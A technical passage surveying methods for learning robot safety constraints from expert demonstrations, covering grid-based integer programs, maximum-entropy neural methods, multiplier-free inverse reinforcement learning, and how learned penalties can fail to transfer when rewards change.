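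In the four-path example, the first path beats both demonstrated ones, so it must contain an unsafe cell. If X is its only cell that isn't on a demonstrated path, X is certainly unsafe. If there are two such cells, at least one is unsafe, but the algorithm can't determine which. The path through W is worse than the demonstrated ones, so it gives no information.

However, experts who always chose the best safe path would have taken the second path, never the third. Chou and colleagues allow for this by assuming that an expert's cost exceeds the lowest possible safe cost by at most some fraction. If that fraction is one third, the third path's cost of 4 implies only that paths costing less than 3 are unsafe, and the first is the only such path.

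The integer program often has many solutions, so the algorithm tests each cell in turn by setting it to safe. If no solution remains, the cell is certainly unsafe. A 5 by 5 grid with a U-shaped unsafe region has 2²⁵, or about 34 million, possible unsafe sets. Knowing that the cells on four demonstrated paths were safe reduced these to 256, and requiring each shorter path to contain an unsafe cell reduced them to 3. More demonstrations would not have separated the last three, because no shorter path goes through only one of the two uncertain cells.

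Chou and colleagues also proved that only the outer shell of an unsafe region, one step deep, can be identified with certainty. Proving that a point is unsafe requires every other point on the path to be safe, so the unsafe point must be one step from a safe one. Knowing the complete shell would be enough to keep out any agent that takes steps of that size. But when the objective is the shortest path, the identified shell has gaps along straight edges, because no shorter path there has just one point inside the region.

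Cells can also represent ranges of a quantity such as slope. In one experiment, a simulated robot crossed hilly ground, where it would slip if the slope reached 0.05. Chou and colleagues divided slopes into steps of 0.005 and recovered the limit exactly from one demonstration, partly because the true limit lay on a boundary between steps. In another experiment, people steered a simulated car around a box and between trees. Since people don't drive perfectly, the researchers treated paths that beat the driver's by more than 10 percent on the task's objective as certainly unsafe, and paths that beat it by less as unsafe with a lower probability. The errors were larger than in any of their other experiments.

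### When the list gets too long

All of these methods start with a list of cells, actions or features, but most robots move continuously. In *Discretizing Dynamics for Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference*, Stocking, McPherson and colleagues (2021) convert continuous motion into a table that Scobee and Sastry's algorithm can use. For a pendulum, they divided the angle and the speed into ten ranges each, giving 100 candidate constraints. They started the pendulum at the centre of each cell, applied each possible force for a short time, and recorded where it ended up and which candidate regions it crossed on the way, so that it couldn't jump over a forbidden one. The method worked for pendulums with two- and four-dimensional states.

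Dividing each dimension into ten ranges gives 10,000 cells in four dimensions. A robot arm with seven joints has an angle and a speed for each joint, which makes 14 dimensions and 10¹⁴ cells. Larger cells would reduce the number, but they are more likely to contain both safe and unsafe states. Smaller cells greatly increase the computing time, which for McPherson and colleagues' algorithm grows roughly with the cube of the number of states. Halving the width of the cells in four dimensions multiplies the number of states by 16 and the computing time by about 4,000.

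Chou and colleagues called the grid the largest shortcoming of their method. *Learning Parametric Constraints in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2019) replaces the grid with shapes described by a few numbers. A box in seven dimensions needs only 14, one for each side. But the designers have to know the type of shape beforehand.

### Finding where the expert pressed against a limit

Later work on control also often avoids sampling better paths. Suppose the reward for moving a robot's hand to position x is −(x − 5)², but the expert always stops at 3. The slope of the reward there is 4, whereas it would be zero at an unconstrained optimum, so the expert could have gained by moving further. The simplest explanation is a limit at 3 with a Lagrange multiplier of 4, which cancels the slope. The Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions generalize this balance and give both the position of a limit and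 the direction in which it restricts movement.

Papadimitriou and Li (2023), in *Constraint Inference in Control Tasks from Expert Demonstrations via Inverse Optimization*, use these conditions to find straight boundaries. They assume that the system's dynamics are known and linear and that the objective is quadratic. Their algorithm searches for the boundary and multipliers that leave the smallest imbalance, adjusting each in turn while holding the other fixed. It adds boundaries one at a time until another would barely reduce the imbalance, which is essentially Scobee and Sastry's stopping rule with a different measure of fit.

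With ten demonstrations of a two-dimensional task, Papadimitriou and Li recovered much more of the safe region than an earlier method based on the same conditions, and mistook unsafe states for safe ones about as often. The earlier method could certify only rectangles around the demonstrated paths. The comparison favours the newer method because it assumes straight boundaries, and the true boundaries were straight. Papadimitriou and Li also chose starting points from which the expert would reach the limits, and they note that inference can be inaccurate when the expert does not reach them.

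Curved limits need a more flexible representation. In *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations*, Qiu, Chiu and Chou (2025) represent the constraint by a Gaussian process, which models an unknown function with an estimate of its uncertainty. They fit it to the places where the expert touched the limit and the directions in which the limit pushed. They used it to infer curved constraints for a simulated quadcopter with a 12-dimensional state and for a real seven-joint arm, but they still needed to know the dynamics.

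Zhang and colleagues removed that requirement by learning the dynamics from the demonstrations. Their method combines the optimality conditions with Chou and colleagues' older idea of looking for better paths. It makes small random changes to the expert's actions and predicts the results with the learned model, so nobody has to carry out the unsafe actions. It treats a change as unsafe if it would have earned more reward than the original. Since the method compares only short stretches, it adds an estimate of future reward so that a quick gain that leads to a dead end doesn't count as an improvement. The constraint is a neural network, so the method doesn't need a list of states or an assumption about the shape of the limit.

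They tested this on four simulated mazes, comparing the 15 percent of positions that each method rated most dangerous with the truly unsafe region. The overlap, measured as the shared area divided by the combined area, averaged 0.707. An earlier method scored 0.425, even though it also had recordings that might include violations. A planner using the new constraints spent 4 to 9 percent of its time in forbidden areas, depending on the maze, compared with 14 to 21 percent using the earlier method's constraints. The planner caused some of these violations itself, since it cut corners in three of the mazes even when it had the true map. The method also relies on a model trained only on the expert's movements, so its predictions become less reliable the further a path strays from them.

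## Learning a constraint with neural networks

Scobee and Sastry's algorithm needs a list of everything that might be forbidden and a full sweep through the states to work out how likely each path is. Neither is possible for a simulated walking robot whose state has 113 numbers. The usual solution is to represent the constraint with a neural network and replace the sweep with runs of a learner that practises in a simulator.

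### The alternating procedure

Most methods alternate between training a policy and adjusting the constraint:

1. Start with a cost of zero everywhere, so that nothing is forbidden.
2. Train a policy to earn as much reward as it can under the current constraint.
3. Run the policy and compare where it goes with where the expert goes.
4. Raise the cost where the learner goes more often than the expert. Lower it where the expert goes more often, but never below zero.
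5. Return to step 2, and stop once the two go to the same places about equally often.

In pseudocode:

```
c(s, a) ← 0 for every state s and action a
repeat:
    π ← policy with the highest J(π, r) among those with J(π, c) ≤ J(π_E, c)
    for every state s and action a:
        difference ← learner's share of visits to (s, a) − expert's share
        c(s, a) ← max(0, c(s, a) + step size × difference)
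until every difference is close to zero
return c
```

Kim and colleagues set the budget in the third line to the expert's own cost under the current constraint, so even a badly wrong constraint can't rule out the expert's behaviour.

Here is one update with three cells and a step size of 1:

| | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert's share of visits | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Learner's share of visits | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
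| Difference | −0.2 | −0.3 | +0.5 |
| New cost | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

Only the third cell's cost increases. If costs could be negative, the first two cells would have negative costs, which would reward the learner just for going where the expert went.

The expert's own cost is still zero, so the next policy has to stay out of cell 3. Suppose it spends 0.4 of its time in cell 1 and 0.6 in cell 2. Cell 2 then gains a cost of 0.1. The expert spends half its time there, so its cost, and with it the budget, rises to 0.05 per step. A learner that avoided cell 2 could now spend a tenth of its time in cell 3. Adding a cost to places the expert uses therefore loosens the limit elsewhere, which is a good reason to take small steps.

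Liu and colleagues illustrate several rounds on a grid. The learner first takes the most direct path to the goal, and the update blocks it. The learner then finds the next-best path, which the update also blocks, and so on until the learner's path matches the expert's. The procedure therefore finds forbidden regions one shortcut at a time and has to train a policy for each.

### Deriving the update for a neural network

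Anwar, Malik and colleagues (2021), in *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, were the first to turn Scobee and Sastry's search into a learning problem that a neural network could solve. Their network is a feasibility function φ(s, a), which estimates on a scale from 0 to 1 whether an action in a state is allowed. For a whole path ξ, φ(ξ) is the product of the values at each step, so one clearly forbidden step makes the whole path forbidden. The probability of a path becomes

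P(ξ) = exp(r(ξ)) φ(ξ) / Z

where Z is the sum of exp(r(ξ)) φ(ξ) over all paths. This is the maximum-entropy formula with a gradual version of the ban. The average log-likelihood of N demonstrations ξ₁ to ξ_N is

L = (1/N) Σ [ r(ξᵢ) + log φ(ξᵢ) ] − log Z

Training adjusts the network's weights to raise L. Let ∇ stand for the derivative with respect to those weights. The rewards don't depend on the weights, so they drop out. Since ∇φ = φ ∇log φ, the last term gives

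∇log Z = (1/Z) Σ exp(r(ξ)) ∇φ(ξ) = Σ P(ξ) ∇log φ(ξ)

This is an average over the paths that a learner would take under the current constraint. The full gradient is therefore

∇L = (average of ∇log φ(ξ) over the demonstrations) − (average of ∇log φ(ξ) over the learner's runs)

Each update raises φ where the expert goes and lowers it where the learner goes. If φ were a table with one entry per cell, and −log φ were the cost, this would be the same update as in the three-cell example. φ would stay at 1 in the first two cells and fall to exp(−0.5), or about 0.61, in the third. Both averages are computed from recorded runs, so the update doesn't require knowledge of the environment's dynamics.

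Anwar and colleagues produce the learner's runs by training a policy with constrained reinforcement learning, using a Lagrange multiplier. A network's output never quite reaches 1, so every action has a slight cost, and no policy could meet a budget of exactly zero. They therefore call for a very small budget. But their listed experimental settings include a budget of 0.0, and also a weight of 0.0 on the entropy bonus, which the derivation needs to make the learner follow the path formula. The experiments therefore support a procedure close to the derived one, but not quite the same.

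Maximising L alone would lower φ for everything absent from the demonstrations. To prevent this, Anwar and colleagues subtract a sparsity penalty, a constant times the sum of |1 − φ(ξ)| over the demonstrations and the learner's runs. A path then stays allowed unless forbidding it improves the fit by more than it increases the penalty. Scobee and Sastry's stopping threshold served the same purpose for lists of cells.

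Training a new policy after every update would be slow, so they reuse runs from an older policy, which trained under an older version φ_old. Importance sampling corrects for the mismatch by weighting each visited state and action by

φ(s, a) / φ_old(s, a)

For example, if φ for some action has dropped from 0.8 to 0.2 since the policy was trained, an up-to-date policy would take that action less often, so each recorded visit counts as a quarter of a visit. The weights are approximate because they assume Z has hardly changed. The algorithm makes at most ten updates per policy, and stops earlier if the estimated Kullback–Leibler divergence between the old and updated policies gets too large. When Anwar and colleagues switched off the weighting or the early stopping, results on a simulated robot got worse.

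### First tests on robots

In the smallest test, an agent earned 3 points each time it drove onto a marked tile on a track. The designers wanted it to drive laps, but an agent without a constraint went back and forth on one tile because that earned more. The other two tests used standard simulated robots, the two-legged half-cheetah and the four-legged ant. Both earned reward for covering distance in any direction. Going backwards was easier for both, but the expert never went further back than a fixed line. The method used one demonstration for the track, 10 for the half-cheetah and 45 for the ant.

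In all three tasks, the new agents reached the expert's level of reward and safety. Agents trained with a plain classifier, which had learned to tell expert runs from the learner's, did much worse. An adapted imitation method did as well as the new one, but its constraint later proved too strict for other robots. The results are stronger evidence that the agents behaved safely than that the learned constraint was correct. The robots' constraint was also very simple, a single limit on one coordinate.

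This kind of network evaluates one state and action at a time, so it can't represent a rule about the order of events, such as turning off the oven before leaving the house. *ILCL* (2025), which learns rules about sequences of events, still used the method as a baseline.

### A game with three players

Kim and colleagues describe the alternating procedure as a game between a policy, a multiplier and a constraint:

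max over c, max over λ ≥ 0, min over π of J(π_E, r − λc) − J(π, r − λc)

The policy π and the multiplier λ work as in ordinary constrained reinforcement learning. The constraint c is the one under which the learner's cost exceeds the expert's by the most. In the delivery robot example, suppose the expert always takes the slow route and the learner starts by taking the fast one. The constraint that best separates them puts all its cost on the fast route, so the learner must then take the slow one.

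After each round, the algorithm chooses the constraint that gives the largest total excess cost over all the policies so far, minus a term that keeps the choice from jumping around. Regret measures how good these choices were. In each round, it is the excess cost per step under the single best constraint in hindsight, minus the excess under the constraint in use. Let ε̄ be the average regret, T the length of the task, and c* the true constraint. The theorem says that training under at least one of the learned constraints gives a policy π with

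J(π, r) ≥ J(π_E, r) and J(π, c*) − J(π_E, c*) ≤ ε̄T

The proof relies on the budget being the expert's own cost. The expert's policy therefore always fits the budget, so the best policy within the budget earns at least as much reward as the expert's. The learner also stays within the budget, so its excess cost over the expert is never above zero under the constraint in use. By the definition of regret, its average excess under any fixed constraint, including the true one, is then at most ε̄T, and at least one round must meet this bound. With an average regret of 0.001 over 1,000 steps, the learner's total cost exceeds the expert's by at most 1, and more rounds can bring the regret towards zero.

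The guarantee requires the expert to be safe, but not good at the task. It also requires that the network can represent the true constraint, that constrained reinforcement learning is solved exactly in every round, and that there are enough demonstrations to measure the expert's costs accurately. It doesn't identify which round produces a good constraint, so Kim and colleagues choose the constraint that does best on validation data. The theorem covers only the task in the demonstrations. Because a constraint learned from a single task can be far too strict, Kim and colleagues developed a version for several tasks.

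They tested the single-task version on a simulated ant with 20 demonstrations, once with a speed limit of 0.75 and once with a diagonal boundary the ant was not allowed to cross. In the table below, the first row for each constraint gives the result after one round of learning. A positive number in the last column means the learner's total cost was higher than the expert's.

| Limit | Rounds | Error in the learned limit | Reward relative to expert | Cost relative to expert |
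|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 1 | 0.249 | −12 | +244 |
| Speed | 10 | 0.006 | +47 | +22 |
| Position | 1 | 0.052 | −569 | −270 |
| Position | 10 | 0.000 | +72 | −134 |

For comparison, they adapted Chou, Berenson and Ozay's older approach, which estimates the constraint once from paths that beat the expert's. Its errors were 0.246 for speed and 0.311 for position. Because the robot's runs were too long for the original sampling method, they replaced it with a search over policies. The comparison is therefore a better test of the value of repeated rounds than of the older algorithm. When they added noise to the expert's actions, their own method no longer recovered the exact limits, but the learner still earned more reward than the expert and was as safe.

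These accurate limits depended on restricting the network to a linear constraint on a single chosen input, the ant's speed in one test and its position in the other. Gaurav (2025), in *Techniques to learn constraints from demonstrations*, instead gave a network every input for a half-cheetah and an ant whose true constraint depended on one coordinate. The learned constraints looked nothing like the true boundary, and the resulting policies matched the expert less well. He attributes this to overfitting, because a limited set of demonstrations covers the input space more thinly as dimensions are added. He proposes comparing each input's distribution in the expert's data with its distribution in the learner's, and keeping the inputs whose distributions differ most.

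*Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) still uses the basic procedure, alternating between training a classifier to separate the learner's states from the expert's and training a policy under the new constraint.

### When outcomes are random

The gradient that Anwar and colleagues derived has the same flaw as the path formula, which treats a lucky outcome as if the expert could have chosen it. McPherson, Stocking and Sastry had fixed this with causal entropy for problems small enough to solve with tables. Baert, Mazzaglia and colleagues extended the fix to neural networks in *Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*.

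Their learner maximises reward plus causal entropy, while matching how often the expert encounters each of a set of features. Each feature has a multiplier, which rises when the learner encounters the feature more often than the expert does, falls when the learner encounters it less often, and never goes below zero. The cost of an action is the sum of its features, weighted by their multipliers. If each feature stands for one cell, the multiplier update is the same as in the three-cell example. In larger problems, a second network learns the features.

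On a grid where the agent sometimes moved in a random direction, greater randomness only slightly reduced the causal entropy method's reward and slightly increased its violations. Two methods based on ordinary entropy got much worse. A version of Chou and colleagues' method recovered the constraints perfectly when nothing was random, but became unreliable as randomness increased. The causal entropy method also did much better than the alternatives on simulated motorway driving, where other cars are unpredictable.

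Baert and colleagues also report lower violation rates and higher rewards on several simulated robots, but causal entropy can't explain these results because those robots' movements involve no chance. The choice of features or other settings may have helped. The violation rate depends heavily on the weight given to entropy. For a simulated swimmer, the final policy violated the constraint on 33 percent of steps at one weight, 0.2 percent at ten times that weight, and 12 percent at a hundred times that weight. Baert and colleagues recommend tuning the weight for each environment, but a designer who doesn't know the true constraint can't measure violations to guide the tuning.

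### Limits on an average or on most runs

A hard constraint poorly describes an expert who sometimes breaks the limit through bad luck or a noisy sensor. Gaurav, Rezaee and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Soft Constraints from Constrained Expert Demonstrations*, fix a budget in advance and look for a cost function under which the expert's average cost stays within it. After training each policy, they add it to a collection. They then choose the cost function that maximizes the lowest average cost among the policies in the collection, while keeping the expert's average cost within the budget.

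They prove that this procedure ends with a policy that behaves exactly like the expert, if there are finitely many policies and no other policy earns the same expected reward as the expert. The proof doesn't show that the learned cost measures danger. It works because every policy found before the end earns more than the expert, so a cost proportional to the reward would rule them all out. In the delivery robot example, the fast route earns 10, the slow route earns 6, the budget is 0.25, and the expert averages a reward of 7. A cost of 0.25/7 per unit of reward gives the fast route a cost of 0.36 and the slow one 0.21. Under this cost, the best policy within the budget is the expert's. But the slow route is perfectly safe, and its cost is 0.21 only because of the reward it earns.

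In practice, Gaurav and colleagues replace the search for the policy with the lowest constraint value with a weighted mixture of all the policies collected, which gives up the guarantee. The learned constraints were still fairly accurate. On four small tasks, their mean squared error was between 0.02 and 0.08, compared with 0.11 to 0.27 for Anwar and colleagues' method. On the ant it was 0.07 against 0.41, and on the half-cheetah 0.05 against 0.35. Gaurav and colleagues suggest that the older method may need more tuning, or may work only for simpler constraints. However, a more accurate constraint didn't always lead to better imitation. On the half-cheetah, the older method matched the expert's movements more closely.

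They also learned a safe following distance from recordings of German motorway traffic. The learned gap between the centres of two cars was roughly 60 to 80 metres at 20 metres per second, and 125 to 150 metres at 40 metres per second, which is three or four seconds at either speed. A person can judge whether this gap is sensible, but there is no true value to compare it with.

Gaurav's thesis also considers constraints on the share of runs that stay within a limit, where at least a share p of runs should have a total cost of no more than b. Because costs are never negative, the chance that a run exceeds b is at most the average cost divided by b. Keeping the average cost at or below b(1 − p) is therefore enough to meet the constraint. For a pole-balancing task where 70 percent of runs should stay within 20, this means an average of at most 6. Any method for soft constraints can then learn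 the limit indirectly.

Gaurav compared this with a method that works on the share of runs directly:

| Task | Required share | Share achieved, indirect | Share achieved, direct | Constraint error, indirect | Constraint error, direct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | 0.6 | 0.86 | 0.72 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| Pole balancing | 0.7 | 0.95 | 0.71 | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| Ant | 0.7 | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.02 | 0.13 |
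| Half-cheetah | 0.5 | 0.72 | 0.61 | 0.16 | 0.08 |

The indirect method is more cautious than necessary, as the inequality suggests. It can also fail. In one grid, some runs started on forbidden cells, which made their cost unavoidable and the tighter average budget very hard to meet. The direct method still found a constraint in that grid. But the direct method left less margin. On the ant, the share had a standard deviation of 0.32 across five training runs, so some runs probably missed the target. The two methods also used different algorithms to train their policies, which makes their results harder to compare.

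### Steadier prices and a head start

Kim and colleagues reduce the multiplier's lag and overshoot with PID control, a standard technique in engineering. Let e be the current excess over the budget, J(π, c) − δ. The price becomes

λ = K_P × e + K_I × (sum of all e so far) + K_D × (latest change in e)

with a floor of zero. The middle term is the ordinary multiplier. The K_P term responds to the current excess immediately, and the K_D term responds when the excess is growing, before it has become large. In their settings, K_P is 100 times K_I, so the same excess would have to persist for 100 updates before the running total contributed as much as the immediate response. The drawback is that there are now three numbers to tune.

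Gaurav and colleagues avoid the multiplier in most of their experiments. They first change the policy until it stays within the budget, then take a step to increase reward, and repeat. To adjust the constraint, they use a fixed penalty that applies only when the expert exceeds the budget. This is simpler, but someone has to choose the size of the penalty.

Training a policy from scratch in every round is also wasteful, so Kim and colleagues start each round with a behavioural clone of the expert, which needs less training to perform well. But a learner that starts close to the expert may take longer to find shortcuts far from the expert's behaviour, and the constraint can't learn to forbid a shortcut that the learner never finds.

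### When the learner resembles the expert

As training continues, more of the learner's behaviour is safe and looks like the expert's. A classifier trained to label all of the learner's behaviour as forbidden then receives conflicting labels for the same states. Liu and colleagues point out that this slows training and can cause the classifier to mark safe states as unsafe. Suppose a safe doorway appears 100 times in the demonstrations and 300 times in the learner's runs. A well-trained classifier would give a visit there a 25 percent chance of coming from the expert, so with the usual 50 percent cut-off it would label the doorway forbidden.

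Positive-unlabelled learning treats the demonstrations as examples of allowed behaviour and the learner's runs as a mixture of allowed and forbidden behaviour, without assuming which is which. *Learning Constraint Network from Demonstrations via Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Memory Replay* (2024) does this by lowering the cut-off. At a cut-off of 10 percent, for example, the doorway would be allowed, while a place that only the learner visits would still be forbidden. The method also discards the learner's low-reward runs, because there is no reason to suspect a violation in a run that earns less than the expert's.

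*Positive-Unlabeled Constraint Learning for Inferring Nonlinear Continuous Constraints Functions from Expert Demonstrations* (2024) presents a later method that first picks out the reliably infeasible parts of the learner's data, then trains an ordinary classifier on those and the demonstrations. The method keeps the infeasible examples from earlier rounds so the classifier doesn't forget them.

Gaurav and colleagues deal with the same overlap by giving more weight to policies and runs that differ from the expert's, which helped only slightly in their tests. Neither approach solves the harder problem of safe places that the learner visits but the expert never does, because their data looks the same as that of a real violation.

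### How failure shows

An oscillating multiplier is fairly easy to spot. When Gaurav and colleagues used a multiplier to adjust the constraint in a small grid, the multiplier's value swung up and down. Most of the expert's demonstrations satisfied the learned constraint at first, but the share later fell. The average constraint over several runs still looked reasonable, so a designer who checked only that final average could have missed the problem.

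The constraint itself can also cycle. Suppose there are two forbidden shortcuts, and each update considers only the latest policy. The update may ban the shortcut the learner has just taken and lift the ban on the other, which the learner then takes in the next round. Gaurav and colleagues saw such cycles when they removed the mixture of past policies. Keeping the old policies in the comparison, as Kim and colleagues also do, means that the constraint has to rule out every shortcut found so far.

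A constraint that grows to forbid every state the expert didn't visit is harder to notice, because the learner commits no violations and may match the expert perfectly. Entropy bonuses can cause this by giving every action some probability. The learner then eventually visits every state it can reach, and training extends the constraint to those the expert didn't visit. Kim and colleagues describe such overly broad constraints as a general weakness of learning from one task. Held-out demonstrations can reveal that a constraint forbids the expert's own behaviour, but not that it forbids safe behaviour no expert showed. A sparsity penalty helps keep the constraint small but may leave out real limits.

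A policy may also stop moving, or never learn to move, because almost everything has a cost. Suppose an untrained network gives every step a feasibility of 0.99. Over 1,000 steps the product is about 0.00004, so the whole run is classed as forbidden. If the expert's cost is much lower than any the learner can achieve, no policy the learner can find fits the budget. The multiplier then keeps rising until the reward hardly matters, and a robot will stand still if that lowers its cost.

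Kim and colleagues ran into this problem when early constraints stopped the policy from learning at all. They added a buffer to the budget, 20 for the speed limit and 100 for the position limit, and shrank it to zero over the course of training. The signs of the problem are a penalty weight that only goes up and a reward that collapses. The violation count doesn't help detect it, because a robot that never moves will usually have no violations.

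## Constraint or penalty: when ordinary inverse reinforcement learning is enough

Many failures in constraint learning involve the Lagrange multiplier, which may oscillate or keep rising until the agent stops moving. Hugessen and colleagues argue that constraint learning doesn't need a separate multiplier. They use ordinary inverse reinforcement learning to find a penalty that, when subtracted from the task reward, makes the expert's behaviour optimal. This reward correction has no budget and no multiplier to adjust its size, so it is simpler to train than a constraint. However, it may be too small for a new task in which breaking the limit yields more reward than it did for the expert.

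### Folding the multiplier into the cost

In the three-player game of Kim and colleagues, the cost c and the multiplier λ appear only as the product λc. If someone has fixed the cost in advance, the multiplier is needed to set its weight against the reward. But an algorithm that is learning the cost anyway can learn the product directly. The game then has only two players:

max over c, min over π of J(π_E, r − c) − J(π, r − c)

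The minimum over π is at most zero because the learner can copy the expert. It is zero when no policy scores higher than the expert on r − c. Solving the game therefore means finding a penalty c that makes the expert optimal, which is inverse reinforcement learning with part of the reward already known.

Hugessen and colleagues prove that the two games have the same value if the class of possible costs is closed under positive scaling, meaning that whenever c is in the class, so is λc for every λ ≥ 0. The simpler game can't have a higher value, because it is the three-player game with λ fixed at 1. It can't have a lower value either, because the product of the best c and λ in the three-player game is itself a cost the simpler game can use. They also prove a stronger result for rewards and costs that are weighted sums of the same features, with any weights allowed. If the set of policies also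 meets a technical condition, any solution to the inverse reinforcement learning problem also solves the constraint problem.

The scaling condition rules out networks that end in a sigmoid, a function that maps any number to one between 0 and 1. Suppose each trip is a single step, and the delivery robot's expert always takes the slow route, worth 6, instead of the fast one, worth 10. The penalty on the fast route then has to be at least 4. A sigmoid can't produce a penalty above 1, so the fast route would still be worth at least 9. A multiplier of 4 or more would solve this, but without one the network itself has to be able to output 4.

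Removing the upper limit loses the theoretical guarantee that Kim and colleagues proved, which assumes a bounded class of costs. Hugessen and colleagues accept this because the guarantee often fails for deep networks anyway.

Even when the two games have the same value, an agent that maximises r − c may not be safe. Under any fixed penalty, an expert who takes the fast route on a quarter of trips is optimal only if both routes have the same value of r − c, and then always taking the fast route is optimal too. Lindner, Chen and colleagues (2024) prove in *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* that sometimes no reward avoids this problem. In their example, an agent chooses repeatedly between two actions and may use each at most half the time, so the only safe policy is to flip a fair coin. Any reward that makes the coin flip optimal must value both actions equally,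 so choosing the same action every time is also optimal.

An entropy bonus helps because it makes the agent randomise in a predictable way. In the maximum-entropy model, a penalty of about 5.1 on the fast route makes it a third as likely as the slow one, so the agent takes it on a quarter of trips, as the expert does. But this match holds only while the rewards stay the same. If the reward for the fast route rose from 10 to 12, the agent would take it on 71 percent of trips.

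### The algorithm and its adjustments

Hugessen and colleagues' algorithm uses critics, which are networks that estimate how much total reward or cost will follow an action. It repeats these steps:

1. Run the current policy in the environment and store what happened.
2. Take a batch of stored steps and compute their costs with the current cost network.
3. Update one critic for the reward and another for the cost.
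4. Adjust the policy to favour actions for which the reward estimate minus the cost estimate is highest.
5. After a set number of policy updates, adjust the cost network to lower the cost of the expert's steps and raise the cost of the policy's.

This is almost the same alternating procedure that other methods use, except that the fourth step subtracts the cost without multiplying it by λ.

The basic version of the algorithm clips the network's output to between 0 and 20 to keep the cost from going negative, and rescales the rewards to suit that range. Clipping can stall learning, because small changes to the network's weights don't change the cost while the output is outside the range. The improved version ends the network in a leaky ReLU, a function that leaves positive numbers unchanged and shrinks negative ones towards zero. It also adds 0.1 times the average squared cost of the expert's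 steps to the training loss, which keeps the cost close to zero where the expert goes and lets it grow freely elsewhere.

Separate critics for the reward and the cost come from methods that use a multiplier. The task reward stays the same while the learned cost keeps changing, so a single critic would have to keep relearning a mixture of the two. The last adjustment is to reset the final layer of a network from time to time. Networks can lose some of their ability to learn during long training, which is a problem here because the policy is trained on the full task reward from the start but on the finished cost only much later. When Hugessen and colleagues combined resets with separate critics, they reset only the cost critic.

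### Results without a multiplier

Hugessen and colleagues tested the algorithm on five simulated robots from an existing benchmark, most of which had to stay on one side of a boundary. They trained each version five times per robot, for 5 million steps each time. They measured the share of runs with at least one violation and the reward earned before the first violation, and summarised each measure with four statistics, including the mean and the median. They mainly compared the algorithm with an implementation of the method that Malik, Anwar and colleagues published in 2021, which learns a feasibility function and uses a multiplier.

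The basic version had a significantly lower violation rate on three of the four statistics. Its rewards were generally higher, but not always significantly. The version with all the adjustments had significantly higher rewards on all four statistics and a significantly lower violation rate on three.

Most of the improvement over the basic version came from replacing clipping with the leaky ReLU and the penalty on expert cost. This raised rewards significantly on three of the four statistics, with the largest effect on a two-legged walker, and increased violations slightly but not significantly. Adding separate critics and resets together gave a small further gain, though neither helped alone.

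Earlier work had suggested that methods with a multiplier cope better with flawed demonstrations. Hugessen and colleagues tested this on the half-cheetah, using data in which 20, 50 or 80 percent of the expert's runs contained a violation. The methods with and without a multiplier both kept violations near zero. The one without earned more reward at all three levels, but the difference was significant only at 20 percent. An older imitation-based method earned no reward before its first violation.

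The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the multiplier, because the two methods also used different reinforcement learning algorithms to train their policies. Hugessen and colleagues tried the multiplier-based method with their own choice of algorithm, but none of the six settings they tested worked consistently well across the robots. That might mean multipliers are hard to tune, or that this combination is a bad one. Results also varied a lot between training runs, and for two of the five robots the methods' confidence intervals overlapped on both measures. Hugessen and colleagues conclude only that their approach can compete with constraint-based methods.

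The clearer advantage of ordinary inverse reinforcement learning is that it needed less tuning. The only setting that was tuned for each robot was the learning rate of the cost network, and only two values were tried. Earlier methods used many settings specific to each robot. But every test used the expert's own task and environment, where a penalty of the right size for the expert is also right for the new agent.

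### Why a correction takes less data

Yue, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, agree that a correction is easier to learn than an explicit constraint. A valid correction only has to ensure that no action scores higher than the expert's. A valid cost has to be higher than the cost of the expert's behaviour for every avoided action that would have earned more reward, because otherwise the expert would have taken it. The other avoided actions must not have a higher cost than the expert's behaviour, since the expert had no reason to take them anyway.

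Dividing the actions this way requires an estimate of each one's advantage, which is the extra reward from taking the action once and then following the expert. Errors in this estimate add to the errors in the learned cost. Yue and colleagues derived upper limits on the number of samples that each approach needs. Leaving out logarithmic terms, these are

correction: 4γ²R²m / ((1 − γ)⁴ε²)

explicit cost: γ²σ²m / ((1 − γ)⁶ε²)

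Here m is the number of state-action pairs, R is the largest possible reward, γ is the discount factor and ε is the error allowed. The quantity σ grows as the smallest nonzero advantage shrinks, because it takes more data to tell whether an action is slightly better or slightly worse than the expert's.

The formula for the explicit cost therefore has an extra factor of 1/(1 − γ)², which is about 11 when the discount factor γ is 0.7 and 10,000 when it is 0.99. The formulas are upper bounds, so they don't prove that learning a constraint must take this much more data. They also assume that the learner can ask about any state and action and receive both a next state and the expert's choice, which recorded demonstrations don't allow. Still, in experiments on four small grids and the half-cheetah, the correction reached safe behaviour sooner than the explicit cost did, as long as the environment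 stayed the same.

### When the rewards change

Liu and colleagues give an example with two paths to a goal. The short path earns 10 but passes through a forbidden state, and the safe path earns 9. The expert always takes the safe path. Any penalty above 1 on the forbidden state would explain this choice. Suppose the algorithm learns a penalty of 1.5, and the designers then reuse it in a task where the safe path earns only 8.

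| | Short path | Safe path | Agent takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original task with penalty | 8.5 | 9 | Safe path |
| Original task with constraint | Forbidden | 9 | Safe path |
| New task with penalty | 8.5 | 8 | Short path |
| New task with constraint | Forbidden | 8 | Safe path |

The penalty and the constraint explain the expert equally well, but only the constraint keeps the agent safe in the new task.

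Yue and colleagues work through a similar case on a 2 by 5 grid, with a reward of 10 at the goal and a discount factor of 0.7. The direct path runs through a forbidden cell, which has a learned correction of −3. Just before that cell, going straight is worth −3 + 0.7 × 7 = 1.9 and the detour is worth 2.401, so the agent takes the detour. In the new environment, the goal is worth 20 and some moves have random outcomes. Going straight is now worth −3 + 0.7 × 14 = 6.8 and the detour is worth 4.046, so the agent crosses the forbidden cell.

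Doubling the reward would have been enough without the randomness, since the detour would then be worth only 4.802. This is a serious weakness, because doubling every reward only changes the units and doesn't affect which policy is best under a constraint.

Yue and colleagues' general condition compares how much each action gains from the change. In the original grid, the detour was better by 0.501. The change raised the value of going straight on by 4.9 and the value of the detour by 1.645. The difference of 3.255 is far larger than the detour's original advantage.

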